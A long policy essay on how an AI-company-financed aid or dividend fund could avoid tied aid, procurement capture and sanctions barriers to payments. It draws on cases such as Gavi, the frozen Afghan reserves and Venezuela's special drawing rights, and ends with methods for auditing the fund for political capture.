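In 2001 the main donor governments agreed, through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, to untie most aid to the poorest countries. The OECD's *Untying Aid* found that the untied share of bilateral aid rose from 46 percent around 2000 to 82 percent in 2008. Progress then stalled. *Aid off course*, a report by campaigners using OECD data, puts the tied share of all bilateral aid at 16 to 19 percent in most years from 2010 to 2023, with the United States by far the largest source of tied aid.

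In 2020, donors formally untied 91.5 percent of the aid covered by the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), according to its background notes, which give the latest official figures. That may have been an unusually good year, because the tied share of all bilateral aid fell to 10.8 percent during the pandemic and then rose again. The DAC amended the Recommendation this year, and the next OECD report is due in 2026.

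Formally untied aid is open to bidders from other countries, but the donor's own firms may still win most of the money. In 2019 and 2020, donors' own firms won about a third of the contracts under the agreement and about half of the value, so their average contract was about twice as large as everyone else's. Eurodad (2018), a network of campaigning groups, found that in 2016 the United Kingdom and Australia sent at least 90 percent of their aid procurement spending to their own firms while reporting all their aid as untied. Some of those firms were probably the best bidders, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

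The agreement does not cover food aid, humanitarian aid or free-standing technical cooperation, which includes much training and advice. A government that sent experts to teach Malawian officials to use one company's model could tie that aid without breaching the agreement. The agreement also applies only to governments, so an AI company could tie every dollar it gave.

### Who wins contracts from pooled money

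Pooled money is harder to tie because the contributor does not choose the supplier. The OECD's *Untied aid in Development Co-operation* describes flexible funding of this kind as "inherently untied". But contributors may still hope for business. McLean's *Multilateral Aid and Domestic Economic Interests* (2015) found that governments gave more to the Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility when their own exporters stood to gain from the funds' programmes. This suggests that removing every commercial benefit could reduce contributions.

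McLean (2020), in *Green Contracts*, examined 8,075 contracts from 1995 to 2015 for Global Environment Facility projects that the World Bank implemented. The recipient government chose the supplier, usually after competitive bidding, while the Bank set the rules and reviewed decisions. Recipients strongly favoured their own firms, which the rules partly allow. Among foreign firms, those from countries that gave the recipient bilateral aid did better than others, even after McLean controlled for wealth, trade and experience with such contracts.

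The advantage was modest. Her main estimate for foreign firms has a coefficient of 0.06 on the logarithm of aid, so a country that gave ten times as much aid had odds of winning at least one contract that year that were higher by a factor of:

10^0.06 = 1.15

Sharing a language with the recipient multiplied the odds by almost five. For goods and non-consulting services, firms also did worse if their government voted differently from the recipient's at the UN.

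McLean thinks recipients choose firms from familiar countries because an unknown supplier might deliver late or badly. Her results would look much the same if recipients were trying to please their donors. Because she measured bilateral aid, her results also do not show that paying into the facility itself brought contracts.

Evidence on timing points more clearly towards pressure. Boucher, Chauvet and Ferry (2024) found in *Foreign Aid and Power Play* that foreign firms won World Bank contracts that were on average 43 percent larger in the half-year before an election in their home country. The pattern was stronger where the home country was an important donor to the recipient, and where it had cut its tied aid substantially. Boucher and colleagues suggest that some governments have replaced tied aid with quiet pressure on recipients. Another possible explanation is that firms look for work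 abroad when an election makes business at home uncertain, probably starting with countries they know.

Only about 25 percent of the roughly $10 billion a year in contracts that the World Bank finances goes to firms from developed economies, while firms in the recipient country win about 60 percent. Zhang and Gutman (2015) found that domestic and regional firms had become increasingly dominant over two decades, except in African construction, where Chinese and Indian competitors were strong. State backing for a winning bidder need not hurt the recipient. The Center for Global Development found no significant relationship between Chinese firms' share of contract value and the outcomes of World Bank projects, although many of those firms are state-owned and may receive subsidies.

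Companies can also influence a fund without help from a government. Malik and Stone studied multinational firms' political activity around World Bank projects. According to ProMarket's summary, they found that American and Japanese multinationals colluded with project authorities, which weakened the Bank's loan conditions. Companies can also gain influence through advice. *Looking for Advice* found that the Bank's formal rules for choosing consultants still leave recipient governments some discretion. An AI company could lend a ministry a free adviser, who might then write a tender that only the company could win. Even an honest adviser might do this, since people tend to specify the system they know.

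### A hundred dollars in credits

Unlike most other contributors, AI companies can give a service that costs them much less than its price. Suppose a company spends $30 on computing for every $100 of model use it sells at list price. The $30 is hypothetical, and the real figure varies by company and model.

| | $100 in cash | $100 in credits at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $100 | $30 |
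| What the recipient can buy | Anything, including a rival's model | The company's own services |
| Cost of changing supplier later | None from the gift itself | Rewriting software, retraining staff |
| What the company learns | Very little | How much people use the model, when, and possibly for what |

The company may get back most of the $30 it spends to provide $100 of free service. If 40 percent of recipients later buy $100 of service at full price, the expected profit is 0.4 × $70, or $28 per recipient. The gift then costs the company $2, but its annual report records a $100 gift.

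The credits may be worth much less than $100 to the recipient. If a clinic could do the same work for $20 by running a freely downloadable model on rented computers, the credits save it $20. The announced value of a long pledge can be even more misleading. A company that promises a fixed amount of use each year for five years, worth $20 million a year at today's prices, can announce a $100 million pledge. If its prices halve every year, all five years of use will cost $38.75 million to buy.

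When the credits run out, a supplier can charge more than its rivals if switching is expensive. Suppose a ministry would have to spend $600,000 to move to a rival that charges $1 million a year. Moving would cost $3.6 million over three years, so the current supplier could charge up to $1.2 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. The ministry could protect itself by requiring at the start that it can export its data and that its software works with more than one model.

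A contributing company's access to recipients' data depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what business customers send it, but it may train them on conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opts out. A fund that gave people free consumer accounts could therefore also give OpenAI their data. Zambia's government held up a large health agreement with the United States over control of health data.

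### What companies and governments offer now

Most of the big programmes for spreading AI abroad are closer to export promotion than to aid. The American AI Exports Program, created by President Trump's executive order in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer other countries complete packages of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and other finance. One stated aim is to reduce dependence on AI from America's adversaries. If a fund helped a poor country pay for such a package, the money would work like aid tied to buying from the American AI industry.

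OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. The programme offers to help governments build data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, so money would flow from the partner towards the company. That may suit a rich Gulf state, but benefit sharing with a country as poor as Malawi would normally send money the other way.

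Offers to poorer countries tend to mix giving with marketing. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of a ChatGPT subscription that normally costs 399 rupees a month. OpenAI did not present this as aid, but if a company could count such an offer at list price, free subscriptions for ten million people would count as a contribution of roughly $500 million. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" for African clinics, starting in Rwanda. The clinics cannot tell from that single total how much of it is money they can spend as they choose.

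China's government has promised AI training for developing countries, and its concessional loans usually require borrowers to hire Chinese contractors and make at least half of their purchases from China. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. A ministry would need suitable computers and engineers to run such a model, but it would not have to pay the maker or send it data, and the maker could not switch the model off. These models increase China's influence in other ways, but a recipient can compare them with every offer of credits.

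### When credits are better than cash

Credits can still be the better gift. In the example, a company willing to spend $30 million could give that much cash or $100 million of service at list price. If the recipients value the service at more than $30 million, they are better off with it. A company can also switch on accounts in a day, whereas a ministry with cash might spend a year on a tender. Credits can also provide access that cash can't buy, since a company may limit its newest model to certain countries or customers, and a small buyer may be unable to get scarce computing power at any price it can afford.

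Clay and colleagues' evidence on mark-ups doesn't settle the question for AI transfers, because those studies mostly concern goods that are expensive to produce. Giving Malawi a tractor it does not want wastes nearly the tractor's whole price, while providing an AI account that goes unused wastes almost no money, though staff may waste time on it.

Recipients sometimes refuse free goods. In 2016 Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, turned down a million free doses of Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. MSF argued that donations came with conditions and let the company avoid a lasting price cut. A month later Pfizer agreed to sell the vaccine to humanitarian organisations at its lowest price. MSF could bargain because it had other money and a public voice, but a health ministry with no vaccine in stock might reasonably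 have taken the doses.

### Vaccine makers at Gavi

Gavi buys vaccines from manufacturers and also gives them two seats on its board, one for those in industrialised countries and one for those in developing countries. Manufacturers know how long it takes to build a production line or, as in the dispute over thimerosal, to change an ingredient, and a board that ignored them could make promises nobody was able to keep. The objection is that they also learn what their main customer plans to buy and help set its priorities.

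Gavi handles conflicts of interest by having members disclose them and recuse themselves from the vote. This works well when a decision concerns one company's product, but less well when it concerns how much money should go to new vaccines in general, because every manufacturer has an interest in the answer. The manufacturers' two votes could not carry such a decision, but a member can persuade others long before a vote.

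The sharpest argument about prices concerns Gavi's advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine. Contributors to an advance market commitment promise to pay a set price for a product that meets a standard. Without that promise, a company might fear that once it had built a factory, a large buyer would push the price too low for it to recover its investment. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine commitment in 2009.

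Any qualifying company could get a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much it promised of the target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million, or 15 percent, for ten years, and so qualified for $225 million. The price was at most $3.50 a dose, with the subsidy adding another $3.50 until it ran out after about 64 million doses. At those maximum prices, each company's first contract was worth:

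300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion

That is $4.25 a dose on average. Pfizer, an American company, got the same terms as Britain's GSK although the United States had contributed nothing, so the contracts did not depend only on what each company's home country had contributed.

MSF and other critics said this was too much. Both companies' vaccines were already on the market or close to it, so the money did little to encourage research, and rich countries were already paying far more for them. MSF campaigned for $5 a child for all three doses, less than half the $10.50 they cost at $3.50 each. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder defended the scheme in 2020. They credited pneumococcal vaccination under it with saving an estimated 700,000 lives, and found that the vaccine had spread through Gavi's countries about five years faster than rotavirus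 vaccine, which had no such commitment.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the vaccine can have been an excellent purchase and still have cost more than necessary. Rotavirus vaccine is a useful comparison, but it had supply problems too, and the companies' production costs were confidential, so outsiders could not tell how low the price might have gone. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India joined as a supplier at $2 a dose. That price shows what competition could eventually achieve, but not what GSK or Pfizer could have charged in 2010.

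For AI, a fund could promise to pay for a result, such as a system that answers mothers' health questions accurately in Chichewa, and let any company compete. The fund should require bidders to show their costs to an auditor before it sets the price.

### Rules for a charter

Cash should be the default because it lets the recipient choose the supplier. Researchers have made many rough estimates of the cost of tying aid, but Clay and colleagues found hardly any systematic studies of what happened after donors untied it. The case for untying therefore rests mainly on prices. A charter could allow credits when the recipient asks for them and has the option of taking cash instead.

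That choice requires an accurate value for the credits. The fund should value them at the company's extra cost of providing them, as confirmed by an auditor, and offer the recipient the same amount in cash as an alternative. In the earlier example, a ministry could choose between $30 and the credits. The extra cost is hard to define because it may be close to zero when computers would otherwise stand idle, and close to the list price when the company has to turn away a paying customer. The fund could use the lower of the audited cost and the price of the cheapest adequate alternative.

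No AI fund has tried setting a fixed value for donated goods or services, but aid donors have faced a similar problem. When governments gave away surplus COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, the OECD's aid committee valued them at $6.72 a dose. Campaigners complained that governments had paid less for some of the doses and had bought them for their own people. The fixed value at least stopped each donor from setting its own.

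Open tendering has been tested more. World Bank contract records suggest that a 2003 reform, which widened competition and increased oversight, reduced signs of corruption such as tenders with only one bidder. McLean's results suggest that political and commercial ties can still matter under competitive rules. AI tenders have an advantage over construction tenders because assessors can compare models' answers without knowing which company made each model. The tender should specify the task rather than the product, and anyone who helped write it should be barred from bidding.

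Barring contributing companies as suppliers would be simpler than recusal, but recipients could lose access to the best models if several leading developers paid into a fund. Under recusal, which is milder, company representatives would leave the room for any decision about suppliers, standards or prices, including decisions that affect a rival, and would not see bids. Nobody appears to have measured whether recusal changes what boards buy, so it would be safer to let companies advise a fund without voting. These rules mean little while a company owns the fund outright, as Anthropic does for now.

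Publishing contracts is cheap, and UNICEF, which buys most of Gavi's vaccines, has published the prices it pays each manufacturer since 2011. The timing seems to matter. In a study of about 3.5 million European government contracts, Bauhr and colleagues found that information released before bidding reduced the risk of corruption, while information released after the award had little effect on its own. A fund should therefore publish the draft specification early enough for a rival to object that only one company can meet it. After the award, it should publish the price, the terms on data and the cost of leaving the contract, so that the next ministry knows what to ask for.

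## Paying people, including those in sanctioned states

A fund that divides its money and chooses its suppliers fairly can still fail to pay anyone in a country under sanctions. Sanctions are legal orders that restrict dealings with a country, organisation or person. A common type, the asset freeze, forbids paying anyone on an official list or releasing their property. Most residents of a sanctioned country are not on any list, and paying them is often lawful, but the money may not reach them.

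### How sanctions reach a neutral fund

A fund with its legal seat in Geneva has to follow Swiss law, which includes the UN sanctions that every member state must apply. American law also affects it. American citizens on its staff must obey American sanctions wherever they work, and so must an American AI company that finances it. The fund's dollars also pass through New York, because banks usually settle dollar payments through correspondent banks there, which hold accounts for other banks.

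Correspondent banks have good reason to be wary of payments linked to sanctioned states. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Paying in euros avoids New York banks, but a European bank may still refuse the payment if it fears losing its American business. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company, INSTEX, to help trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one deal, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, so fear of American penalties may not fully explain why it did so little.

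A host government can give an international body immunity from lawsuits and asset seizure, as Switzerland has done for Gavi and the Global Fund. This helps protect a fund from creditors, but it does not oblige any bank to serve the fund or stop the United States from sanctioning the people who run it. Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* notes that in 2025 the United States sanctioned members of the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague and has about 125 member states. If the United States sanctioned an AI-financed fund itself, American companies would have to freeze any dividends they owed it.

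### Fifty dollars to Kabul

Suppose the fund wants to send $50 to a poor widow in Kabul. American licences allow most ordinary payments to Afghans who are not on a list. The fund would probably send $5 million in one transfer to a local payment company, which would then pay 100,000 people. This saves on fees, but one refusal can stop all 100,000 payments. The money could stop at any of these points:

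1. The fund's Swiss bank may refuse to send money to Afghanistan at all.
2. A correspondent bank in New York may delay the transfer for weeks, return it or, if it finds a listed name, freeze it.
3. The Afghan bank may have no correspondent willing to deal with it.
4. The Afghan central bank, which the Taliban control, may limit cash withdrawals.
5. The payment company's software may confuse the widow with a listed person who has a similar name. The company itself is off limits under American rules if listed persons own half of it or more.
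6. The phone network may be down. In September 2025 the Taliban cut off internet and mobile service across the country for about two days.
7. A local official, or the shopkeeper who turns her phone balance into cash, may demand a share.

The law requires a bank to stop the payment only if it would reach a listed person or company. Otherwise a refusal is usually the bank's own choice. Bankers use the term "de-risking" for dropping a whole category of customers instead of checking each one. A bank might earn a few thousand dollars on the $5 million transfer, and checking it properly could cost more than that.

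Aid organisations have found ways around the banks. The UN flew at least $2.9 billion in banknotes into Afghanistan between the Taliban takeover and early 2024. Others use hawala, a network of brokers who pay out cash locally and settle the debts among themselves later. These methods are hard to audit. *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025) found that small local groups suffer most from bank refusals because they cannot afford the lawyers and compliance staff that large charities have. Many of them can get foreign money only through the UN or an international charity.

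### Sanctions and the flow of aid

These problems affect much of the world's emergency aid. In March 2023, UN sanctions applied in nine of the ten largest operations of the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

Somalia is the most worrying precedent. The United States listed the armed group al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation in 2008, and American aid to Somalia fell by 88 percent over the next two years. A famine in 2011 killed roughly 260,000 people. Drought was a major cause, and al-Shabaab also expelled aid agencies, so nobody can say how many people would have survived if the money had kept coming. The UN added a humanitarian exemption to its Somalia sanctions in 2010. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) reports one aid organisation's view that banks and others had only recently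 begun to behave as the exemption intended.

American sanctions policy also affects loans from development banks. Several laws require US representatives at these banks to oppose most loans to certain governments, including those that Washington designates as sponsors of terrorism. Under a 1996 law, if an international lender approves a loan to Cuba's government over American opposition, the Treasury must withhold the same amount from its payments to that lender.

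Without such a penalty, an instruction to vote no has less effect, since the United States cannot outvote the World Bank's other members. Some of the laws, including a 2018 law on Nicaragua, also make exceptions for basic needs, and the World Bank approved $80 million for Nicaragua in 2021 after two hurricanes. Most of these laws cover particular institutions, so a new AI-financed fund would not automatically fall under them. But Congress could add it, and any US government representative on its board would then have to vote as instructed.

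### Special drawing rights that nobody could spend

A fixed formula sets each country's share but does not determine who may collect it. When the IMF distributed special drawing rights in August 2021, it credited about $5 billion worth to Venezuela's account and about $450 million worth to Afghanistan's, but neither country could use them.

IMF members disagreed about who governed Venezuela and Afghanistan. BusinessLIVE's *IMF puts hold on Afghanistan's access to SDR reserves* (2021) reports that Venezuela lost access to its reserves in 2019, when more than 50 members holding a majority of the IMF's shares refused to recognise Nicolás Maduro as president. Afghanistan lost access days after the Taliban took Kabul, amid pressure from the US Treasury. An IMF spokesperson said the organisation was "guided by the views of the international community". In practice, this means the members with most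 of the votes. The G7 and the rest of the European Union have enough votes to decide if they agree.

Venezuela regained access to its IMF reserves this year. After an American military operation removed Maduro in January, Washington backed Delcy Rodríguez's government and pressed the IMF to deal with it (Washington Examiner (2026), *IMF resumes relations with Venezuelan authorities for first time since 2019*). The IMF resumed dealings on 16 April, after members holding more than half the votes were dealing with her government. The IMF (2026) put Venezuela's special drawing rights and its other reserve claim on the fund at about $4.9 billion. In July the government drew $346 million to rebuild after earthquakes (Martinez (2026), *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes*). But Venezuela's gold was still in the Bank of England, where a separate British rule on recognition applies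 (Lopez (2026), *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule*).

Members have reached no such agreement about the Taliban. The IMF still lists special drawing rights worth roughly $400 million for Afghanistan.

A fund could pay households without taking a position on who governs their country, but it would still need permission to operate there. In Afghanistan, asking the Taliban for permission might look like recognising them as the government.

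### Afghanistan's frozen reserves

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the United States froze about $7 billion that the country's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In September 2022 the United States moved half to a new Swiss foundation, the Fund for the Afghan People, and left the rest in New York, where relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 and other creditors of the Taliban were trying to claim it.

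The creditors have so far lost. An appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the central bank's legal immunity protected the money, and in March 2026 it refused to reconsider, with five judges dissenting (TLB, *Havlish v. Taliban*, 2026). The creditors have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. But the ruling does not release the money to Afghans, because the president's order still freezes it. *Overseas Contingency Operations*, a memorandum from the US Treasury's inspector general (Sullivan, 2026), reported that the Treasury took no steps to unfreeze the money in the first quarter of the year. The freeze will end unless the president renews the underlying emergency by 10 February 2027.

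The Swiss half is safer from creditors but has been almost as inaccessible to Afghans. SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, reported that by September 2023 the foundation had spent nothing for their benefit and that the American government was unwilling to support returning the money to the central bank. SIGAR later suggested that the United States consider taking back custody of the money (WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion-dollar Afghan fund* (2025)).

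The Afghan Fund (2026) reported assets of $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up 4 percent from a year earlier. In June 2026, nearly four years after the foundation began, its board approved a policy for paying money out but announced no payments. The board met in Washington and welcomed a new American member, so basing the foundation in Switzerland has not removed American influence.

This caution has a reasonable defence. Central bank reserves exist to support a currency and pay for imports, and spending them on food would have left Afghanistan with less protection later. The foundation has also kept the money away from the Taliban. But other aid shrank while the foundation waited. The United States ended almost all its assistance to Afghanistan in 2025, according to SIGAR (2025).

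### The humanitarian exemption

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, with fourteen votes in favour and India abstaining. It exempts money, goods and services from UN asset freezes if they are necessary for humanitarian aid or other activities that support basic human needs. HLS PILAC (2023), a legal research programme at Harvard, explains that the exemption also covers any new UN sanctions unless the Council decides otherwise.

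Several Council members worried that the exemption would help terrorists, so they limited it to two years for sanctions against ISIL and al-Qaida. In December 2024 the Council voted unanimously to remove the time limit through Resolution 2761. Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) describes the negotiations as "relatively smooth". A similar exemption had applied to the UN's Taliban sanctions since 2021.

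Governments also impose their own sanctions, which the resolution does not change. Within days of the resolution, the United States issued general licences for most of its sanctions programmes. These are standing permissions that aid groups can use without applying. By late 2024 the European Union had exemptions in 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, according to Debarre, while the United Kingdom had not adopted an exemption covering all of its sanctions. Any of these governments can withdraw its permission, so a fund that relied on an American licence would remain open to American pressure.

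There is some evidence that banks changed their behaviour after the resolution. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid charity, told Debarre that banks investigated its payments 40 percent less often in the following months. In Yemen, another organisation got blocked payments released by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance. But by November 2023 the Norwegian charity was reporting a 300 percent rise in de-risking.

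Surveys are less encouraging. In an October 2024 survey of 23 aid organisations, reported by Spencer and Alderson, about 80 percent knew of the resolution, but only 10 percent had noticed any change in how hard it was to transfer money. In late 2025 the Charity & Security Network surveyed 20 non-profits, mostly American. Three quarters had experienced delayed or rejected wire transfers since 2016, and 45 percent said their bank or payment provider had not explained its restrictions. Both samples are small, and organisations with banking trouble were probably more likely to answer. Still, the results suggest that many aid groups have seen little benefit from the exemption.

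More legal clarity may not be enough if banks find the business unprofitable. A 2023 US Treasury study found that profit was the main reason for de-risking. Only 5 percent of the non-profits in the later survey said a provider had given this reason, but a bank may prefer to blame regulations. An AI-financed fund could pay a bank's compliance costs. It could also ask governments for what Debarre calls "letters of comfort", in which they promise not to pursue a bank for specified payments.

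### Would a cash dividend qualify?

The exemption depends on both who pays and what the money is for. It covers the UN, international organisations, certain humanitarian bodies such as the Red Cross, and charities that have government or multilateral funding and take part in UN-coordinated relief. It also covers their grantees and partners while they are doing that work.

A private foundation set up by an AI company would probably not qualify by itself. A charity funded only by that foundation probably wouldn't either, because it would have no government or multilateral funding. The foundation could pay through the World Food Programme or a charity that already qualified. If governments created the fund by treaty, it would have a much better claim to be an international organisation.

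A $50 payment to families who can't afford food clearly supports basic human needs. A dividend for every resident is harder to justify, because some recipients would be rich and a few might be on a sanctions list. The resolution calls for aid providers to make reasonable efforts to limit how much listed people benefit, so the fund would have to screen for them. In sanctioned countries, the fund could restrict payments to poor districts and describe the payments as humanitarian, while paying every resident of other countries. Afghans would then have a narrower entitlement than Malawians, but that might be better than none.

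Delivering even an exempt payment may require goods that other sanctions forbid. The exemption covers only asset freezes. UN sanctions also ban most exports of electronics to North Korea, so a fund would need separate approval from a Security Council committee to ship phones there.

### Governments, agencies or households

Paying a government can be the cheapest method, since one transfer reaches a whole country, but it also gives officials the most opportunity to steal. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid between 1990 and 2010. In quarters when a country received aid equal to 1 percent of its yearly output, its residents' deposits in secretive offshore banking centres rose by about 3.4 percent compared with a country that received none, while deposits in other foreign centres did not rise. The increase implied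 that about 7.5 percent of the aid had leaked abroad.

The researchers could not see who owned the accounts. Some of the money may have been contractors' honest profits, but that makes it hard to explain why only the secretive financial centres received it. The estimate also excludes anything officials stole and spent at home, so it could understate total theft. Leakage was higher in the most aid-dependent countries, which is worrying for a fund large enough to become a poor country's main source of income.

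Aid agencies offer better protection, but they need staff, vehicles and offices in areas that someone else controls. In 2023 the United States and the World Food Programme suspended food aid across Ethiopia after finding widespread theft. In 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its food aid in Yemen in a dispute with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, over theft and the biometric registration of recipients. Whoever controlled the register would have had considerable power over who got food.

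Authorities can take a large share of a payment through the exchange rate. In Syria, the government made aid agencies convert dollars at an official rate far below the market rate. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha estimated that this diverted 51 cents of every aid dollar spent there in 2020. If a $50 payment had lost the same share, a family would have received about $24.50 worth of Syrian pounds. A fund should therefore check that the money arrived and also compare what recipients can buy with the amount it sent.

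| Paid to | Main obstacle under sanctions | Who can divert it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Recognition, and officials on sanctions lists | Ministers and the central bank |
| Aid agency | Nervous banks and suppliers | Contractors and local authorities |
| Household | Reaching a lawful payment company | Payment agents and local officials |

Direct mobile payments have reached people quickly in at least one poor country. Togo launched the Novissi programme in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered a voter card number. If the records listed the applicant as an informal worker in an eligible area, the first payment could arrive within minutes. In the first months, more than half a million people received payments of up to about $20 a month.

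GiveDirectly later paid for an extension to poor rural areas. Researchers used satellite images to find the poorest districts and phone records to estimate which subscribers in them were poorest. In their tests, this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering. A complete register of household incomes would have done better, but Togo did not have one.

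Novissi also left the government with a lot of control over who was paid. Officials decided which occupations and districts qualified, and the programme excluded anyone without a voter card, so people who had refused to register for an election they considered unfair could lose the payment. The phone companies knew who received money and could suspend a number. A less scrupulous government could easily have favoured its supporters, though none of this shows that officials did.

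Togo was not under sanctions, so an Afghan trial is more relevant to the widow in Kabul. Michael Callen, Miguel Fajardo-Steinhäuser, Michael Findley and Tarek Ghani tested digital payments to very poor households headed by women under Taliban rule. Nearly all the women used the money, and their food security and mental well-being improved. The researchers looked hard for diversion and found none. Delivery cost less than 7 cents per dollar. These results are impressive, but the trial reached only a few thousand women through local partners, and the Taliban would have much more to gain from interfering with payments to millions.

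Identity checks can reduce theft, but they can also exclude people. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that biometric cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh cut leakage from a public jobs programme by 41 percent. They later found that stricter identity checks in Jharkhand had stopped some genuine recipients from getting their food rations. In Afghanistan, many women lack identity documents or a phone of their own, so a strict system could leave male relatives in control of their money. A fund could accept several kinds of proof and let people choose between phone companies. Keeping the full list of recipients outside the country would also be safer.

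### When the money strengthens the wrong people

There is a serious case for restricting such payments. Suppose a fund paid $50 a month to a million households in territory that an armed group controlled, and the group took a tenth. It would collect:

1,000,000 × $50 × 12 × 0.10 = $60 million a year

That could pay a lot of fighters. Even if the group took nothing directly, it would gain by taxing the shops where recipients spent their money. A sanctioned government could also cut its welfare spending and use the savings for its army.

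Debarre found no reported evidence that Resolution 2664 had led to diversion or a significant increase in benefits to listed groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but her evidence came partly from organisations that want to keep the exemption, and Ireland, which co-wrote the resolution, funded the study. Some payments to listed groups are also unavoidable, and Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) cites staff taxes in Yemen and north-west Syria as an example. American auditors reported in 2024 that partners using American aid money had paid at least $10.9 million in taxes and fees to the Taliban authorities since 2021, which is a considerable sum but a small share of the total aid.

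Cash for households may be less useful to armed groups than projects are. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found that a village construction programme in the Philippines increased violence, apparently because insurgents attacked it to stop the government from winning support. They also found that violence fell when poor families there received cash payments. Those payments came from the government the insurgents were fighting, so the result may not hold where an armed group already rules. But the findings suggest that money spread across thousands of homes is harder to attack than a single building site.

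The risk seems acceptable when payments are small and regular surveys show that people keep nearly all of the money. If a tenth went to an armed group, the fund would have to weigh $540 million for poor families against $60 million for fighters, and some wars would be deadly enough to justify stopping the payments. The fund should publish its threshold for stopping in advance and apply it to every country, so that no contributor could invoke it selectively.

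### Holding a country's share until it can be paid

The separate account for a suspended country's share would be a form of escrow, which releases money when set conditions are met. This arrangement can preserve the money. Venezuela's frozen special drawing rights remained intact after almost five years, and the frozen reserves in the Fund for the Afghan People grew. But money that arrives in 2026 does little for a child who was hungry in 2021. A household due $50 a month would have missed $2,800 between August 2021 and April 2026, and paying it all at once would make the family a target for thieves.

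The release conditions matter even more. Venezuela got access only after its government changed and powerful states approved of the new one. An AI-financed fund should release money when an independent auditor confirms that a payment method works, regardless of who governs the country, and no contributor should be able to veto the release. The charter should also forbid using the money for other purposes, because a growing unspent balance will tempt governments and creditors.

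Escrow should be the last resort. While direct payments are blocked, the fund could give much of the country's share to aid agencies that qualify for the humanitarian exemption, and pay refugees from the country who live where banks will serve them. It should hold the rest in escrow, in more than one currency and outside the contributor's home country. Before the first payment, the fund could ask the main sanctioning governments for licences lasting several years, with written protection for banks over payments made before a licence was withdrawn. The US government might refuse, but it would have to do so before there was a particular vote or mining contract to bargain over.

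## Testing whether a fund has been captured

Even if a fund's charter forbids favours, someone outside the fund has to check whether its staff and contributors obey it. An auditor could recompute every payment from the published formula, test whether departures from the formula correlate with political ties, check whether contract winners come from the contributors' home countries, and then read the records explaining the exceptions. The order matters because the auditor can use the results of each step to decide where to look in the next.

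### Recomputing the payments

Suppose a fund divides $1 billion among the three invented countries by IDA's formula, with equal ratings, and the auditor finds these payments:

| Country | Formula amount | Amount paid | Difference | Reason on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | $217 million | $239 million | +10% | "Fragile transition" |
| Belona | $299 million | $299 million | 0 | None needed |
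| Costria | $484 million | $462 million | −5% | None |

The auditor would ask who proposed Avaria's extra $22 million, and whether other countries in the same situation got a similar top-up. The auditor should also download the population and income figures from their original publishers. If someone had altered the fund's own copy, as World Bank staff altered China's data for *Doing Business*, the payments would match the formula and still be wrong. A second list should cover late payments and waived conditions, since a favour need not involve extra money.

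The Global Fund carried out part of this exercise in 2025, when it cut grants it had already approved because it was unsure how much of the pledged money would arrive. Staff took back 16 percent of the money they expected each grant to have left at the end of June, a total of $1.6 billion, then returned $166 million after looking at individual countries. The *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025) by the fund's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), found that staff had applied the formula consistently. It also describes how regional departments had offset increases in one country with cuts in another in the same region, regardless of needs elsewhere. Staff caught this error in time, and later reviews reversed the changes.

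The OIG did not assess the design of the formula or test whether the $166 million followed anyone's political ties. An auditor looking for capture would start with that money because it was the discretionary part.

### Looking for a political pattern

Once the auditor has several years of differences, a regression can show whether they follow politics:

ln(paid ÷ formula) = country effect + year effect + *b* × member + *c* × alignment + *d* × ties + error

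- **Paid ÷ formula** is what a country received in a year divided by what the formula gave it. The logarithm is zero when the two are equal and about 0.10 for Avaria.
- The **country effect**, the **year effect** and **member** (1 for a year on the Security Council, otherwise 0) work as in Kuziemko and Werker's regression. Here the country effect would absorb a permanent top-up for small islands, for example, and the year effect a budget shortfall.
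- **Alignment** is the share of General Assembly votes in which the country sided with the largest contributor the year before.
- **Ties** measures trade with that contributor, or military links such as bases and arms sales. An auditor would probably enter these separately.
- The **error** is whatever remains unexplained.

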